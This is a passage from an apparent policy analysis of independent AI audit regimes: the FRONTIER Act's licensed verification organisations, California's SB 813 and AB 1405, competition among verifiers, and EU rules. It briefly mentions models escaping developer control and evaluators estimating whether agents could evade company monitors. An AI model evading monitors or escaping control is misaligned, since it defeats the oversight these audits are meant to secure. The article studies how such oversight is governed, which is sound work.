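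The Accord may have mattered more politically. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators, many of whom have ties to effective altruism. The signatories also wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn their promises into law. Congress already had a bill that would go much further.

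### Two audits in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. To count, such an event would have to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

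One audit would check each year whether a company had followed its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it would have to publish. This would apply to any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The outside auditor would need no licence, but its fee couldn't depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire, presumably couldn't hire Goodfire for this work.

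The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough, a judgement the Accord leaves to the company. It would report at least every six months and would also cover models the company used only internally.

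Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is awkward for an auditor such as METR, which can estimate whether agents could evade a company's monitors but has no special knowledge of how much a model will help medicine or the economy. If the estimate of the benefits is generous, safeguards could pass the test even when a great deal of risk remains.

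The bill provides stronger access than any existing agreement. The IVO would have access to whatever records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, without redactions, and its report would have to describe any material limits on that access. The government would receive the report when the company does, whereas METR has usually given companies a private version first. The company would still publish the redacted version, but officials could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction they considered too broad.

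The consequences are less complete than they look. A company that refused access or failed to file a report could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation for each day, or $365 million over a year. The same fine would apply if it broke its own framework. But suppose an IVO finds that a company's monitoring is inadequate and recommends changes:

- Within 14 days, the company has to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do.
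- Within another 7 days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the Commerce Department a response that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The bill sets no fine for an inadequate response, although the department's regulations could make some repairs compulsory. The strongest power applies only to an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found one would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

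The bill is weakest on retaliation. It would shield an IVO from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, but not from a lawsuit by an AI company over a harsh report. The bill also gives the IVO access to employees without protecting those who speak candidly, which seems a serious omission after OpenAI's dismissals in October. An earlier draft had a section on whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors present the FRONTIER Act as part of a wider package, so whistleblower protection could return in another bill.

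In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before it could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first, and a court could normally review only the final order. Anthropic's version would better protect companies from mistaken or politically motivated orders, but it would delay action in cases where a few days might matter. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic agreed to rewrite that wording after safety advocates criticised it.

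### How an IVO gets and loses its licence

Under Fathom's model, the government sets the results companies must achieve, and licensed private bodies compete to check them using their own methods. Fathom argues that verifiers can then improve their tests as the science changes, whereas a method written into law would go out of date. California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, is a milder version of this scheme, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. The table compares the federal bill with the enacted Californian text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces.

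| Question | FRONTIER Act | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the licence? | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Who has to use an IVO? | The largest developers | Nobody |
| Who chooses the IVO? | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | The company, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written | The company may pay market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result |
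| What can cost an IVO its licence? | Misleading plans, lost independence, obsolete methods, or approving models that prove inadequately protected | Conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records, or lapses in cybersecurity |

To get a licence under the federal bill, an applicant would submit a plan of its tests, methods and staff, and the under secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough repair, and that the company had failed to make it. This would give an IVO a strong reason to write down every concern, but it may also produce long, defensive reports in which the important warnings are hard to find.

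California calls its licence a designation and has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the scheme as a voluntary framework. Companies would still have some reason to use it, because a court hearing a claim for harm could treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

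### Whether companies would choose lenient verifiers

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depended on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". But under both versions of the IVO model, the company still chooses and pays its verifier, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

Good evidence on competing verifiers comes from a similar market, car emissions testing in New York State, where drivers choose which licensed private garage tests their car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Competition therefore seems to have made inspections more lenient, which is a concern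 for any scheme that relies on competing verifiers.

An AI verifier's report would be more visible than a garage's test result, and journalists would notice if a company switched verifiers after a bad report. But having fewer buyers makes the problem worse. Perhaps half a dozen companies would need an IVO under the federal bill, so losing one client could cost a verifier a large part of its income. The bill doesn't stop a company from switching.

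Fathom answers that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. This works only if failures are common enough to show which verifiers are lenient. Suppose a careful verifier's clients have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a lenient verifier's clients have a 2% chance. After ten years, about 10% of careful verifiers (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 18% of lenient ones (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would have a catastrophe on their record, so more than four out of five lenient verifiers would still have a clean one.

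A better tool in the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier one. This resembles the remeasurement of emissions in Gujarat, but those checks were random and routine, while the bill leaves them to the under secretary's discretion. Rechecking a random sample of every verifier's findings each year would probably deter leniency much more than the threat of losing a licence after a disaster. The government could also assign verifiers itself.

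According to CNBC, Anthropic backed both of California's new laws on auditors in August, and OpenAI endorsed them the day the governor signed them. OpenAI has also told one of the federal bill's sponsors that it supports the IVO provision. This support may well be sincere, but it would be more impressive if the scheme didn't let companies choose their verifiers.

### Whether licensing would protect incumbents

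Licensing can also shut out newcomers. An IVO would need a plan for judging a company's whole approach to catastrophic risk, which favours established evaluators and large firms with lawyers. A specialist such as SecureBio could work as a subcontractor, but another organisation would then be responsible for the report. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to register, but lets licensed accountants meet its main rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards. The bill text on CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026) has no similar provision for nonprofit AI laboratories, which usually know far more about models than accountants do.

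Audit quality can improve when stricter rules drive some auditors out of the market. After the United States tightened its oversight of financial auditors in 2002, more than 600 small audit firms left the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that these firms had been of lower quality than those that stayed, and that their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors. But American accounting still had plenty of firms left, while frontier AI has only about a dozen evaluators, some of which would fail a strict test of independence.

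When the European Union tightened its rules for the private bodies that certify medical devices, so few qualified in time that lawmakers in 2023 gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to comply. The FRONTIER Act deals with the risk of a shortage by starting the duty to use an IVO one year after the department first licenses one with room for a client, so the duty never starts if nobody qualifies. If only one organisation qualifies, every large developer would have to use it, and the law would create the dependence on one evaluator that critics of METR worry about. A regulator would also hesitate to revoke the only licence. The bill would at least require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs and the barriers to entering the market.

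Political control of the licence seems a more serious danger than incumbency. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary who decides whether an applicant is independent enough. An administration that disliked evaluators with links to effective altruism could find reasons to refuse them, and one friendly to the AI companies could license weak verifiers. Under the bill, expert panels would advise on licences, but the under secretary would decide.

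### An overseer for the auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to regulate financial auditors, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards, and can fine or ban auditors. Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers fund most of its work. Its inspectors review a sample of each firm's audits, every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for the rest, so they can find a bad audit before the client collapses.

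The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors of US public companies, judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections and 39% in 2024. The rate among all audits is probably lower, because inspectors often pick risky ones. Still, the findings show that licensed, experienced auditors with agreed standards often fall short without any scandal to reveal it. There is little reason to expect AI evaluators to do better.

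An overseer also needs protection from capture. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired helped pass on the information.

AB 1405 comes closer than any other American law to creating an overseer for AI auditors. California's Government Operations Agency has to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's.

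Its independence rules are more specific than those in the evaluators' own AEF-1 standard. Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the audited company while working on the audit, or audit a subject for which they had material responsibility at that company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but the enacted text does not. The rules would have barred the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic from the November assessment if it had been a covered audit. It probably would not have been, because the law covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

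A body the size of the PCAOB, whose budget was about $400 million in 2025, would be far larger than needed to oversee a dozen evaluators. A small team that reopened a few AI audits a year would be enough, provided its members could see the unredacted evidence.

### Audits by public bodies

Governments could instead do the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the AIES conference on AI and ethics, compared nine auditing regimes in other industries to decide who should audit advanced AI. It recommended that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and the companies' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security, under public oversight. Public bodies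 in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might then need hundreds of staff, as they do for nuclear safety.

American practice in 2026 was nearly the reverse, since private nonprofits had the deepest publicly known access to the companies. The paper's argument about sensitive information still holds, particularly for weapons. But it depends on a public body with the money to do the work and the freedom to publish results, which the British institute currently has and the American one doesn't.

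An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts set 90 days. In September, advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework for this arrangement (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A public auditor doesn't depend on fees from the developers it audits, but outsiders can't judge whether it is lenient unless they know what it tests for.

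Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the provider to give access to the model, including its source code. It can also require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

### What is in force

As of December 2026, the EU comes closest to requiring AI companies to accept outside evaluation. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following the Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

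Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. While evaluators are so scarce, the second exception could excuse quite a few companies. Signatories also promise not to take legal action against independent testers of released models for their tests or findings, as long as the testers follow certain rules. The Code covers tests of models, not audits of a company's conduct.

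California's transparency law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It also includes whistleblower protection and a civil penalty (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. An employee who took a concern to METR would probably not be covered, although METR might be better able than an official to understand it.

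Connecticut's SB 5, signed in May, began to take effect on 1 October. The law covers protections for whistleblowers on frontier models, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). It also has the state's consumer protection department run a pilot programme on independent verification (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* asked a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether to create a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs) and, if so, whether the state could license them.

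SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before its rules are due, and AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors starts in 2029. So none of the American laws in the table yet requires a frontier company to have an outside audit.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act pending before a House committee after its referral on 23 July. If it became law, states could no longer impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. That would threaten much of SB 53. California's two laws on auditors would probably survive, because they put no duties on developers. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
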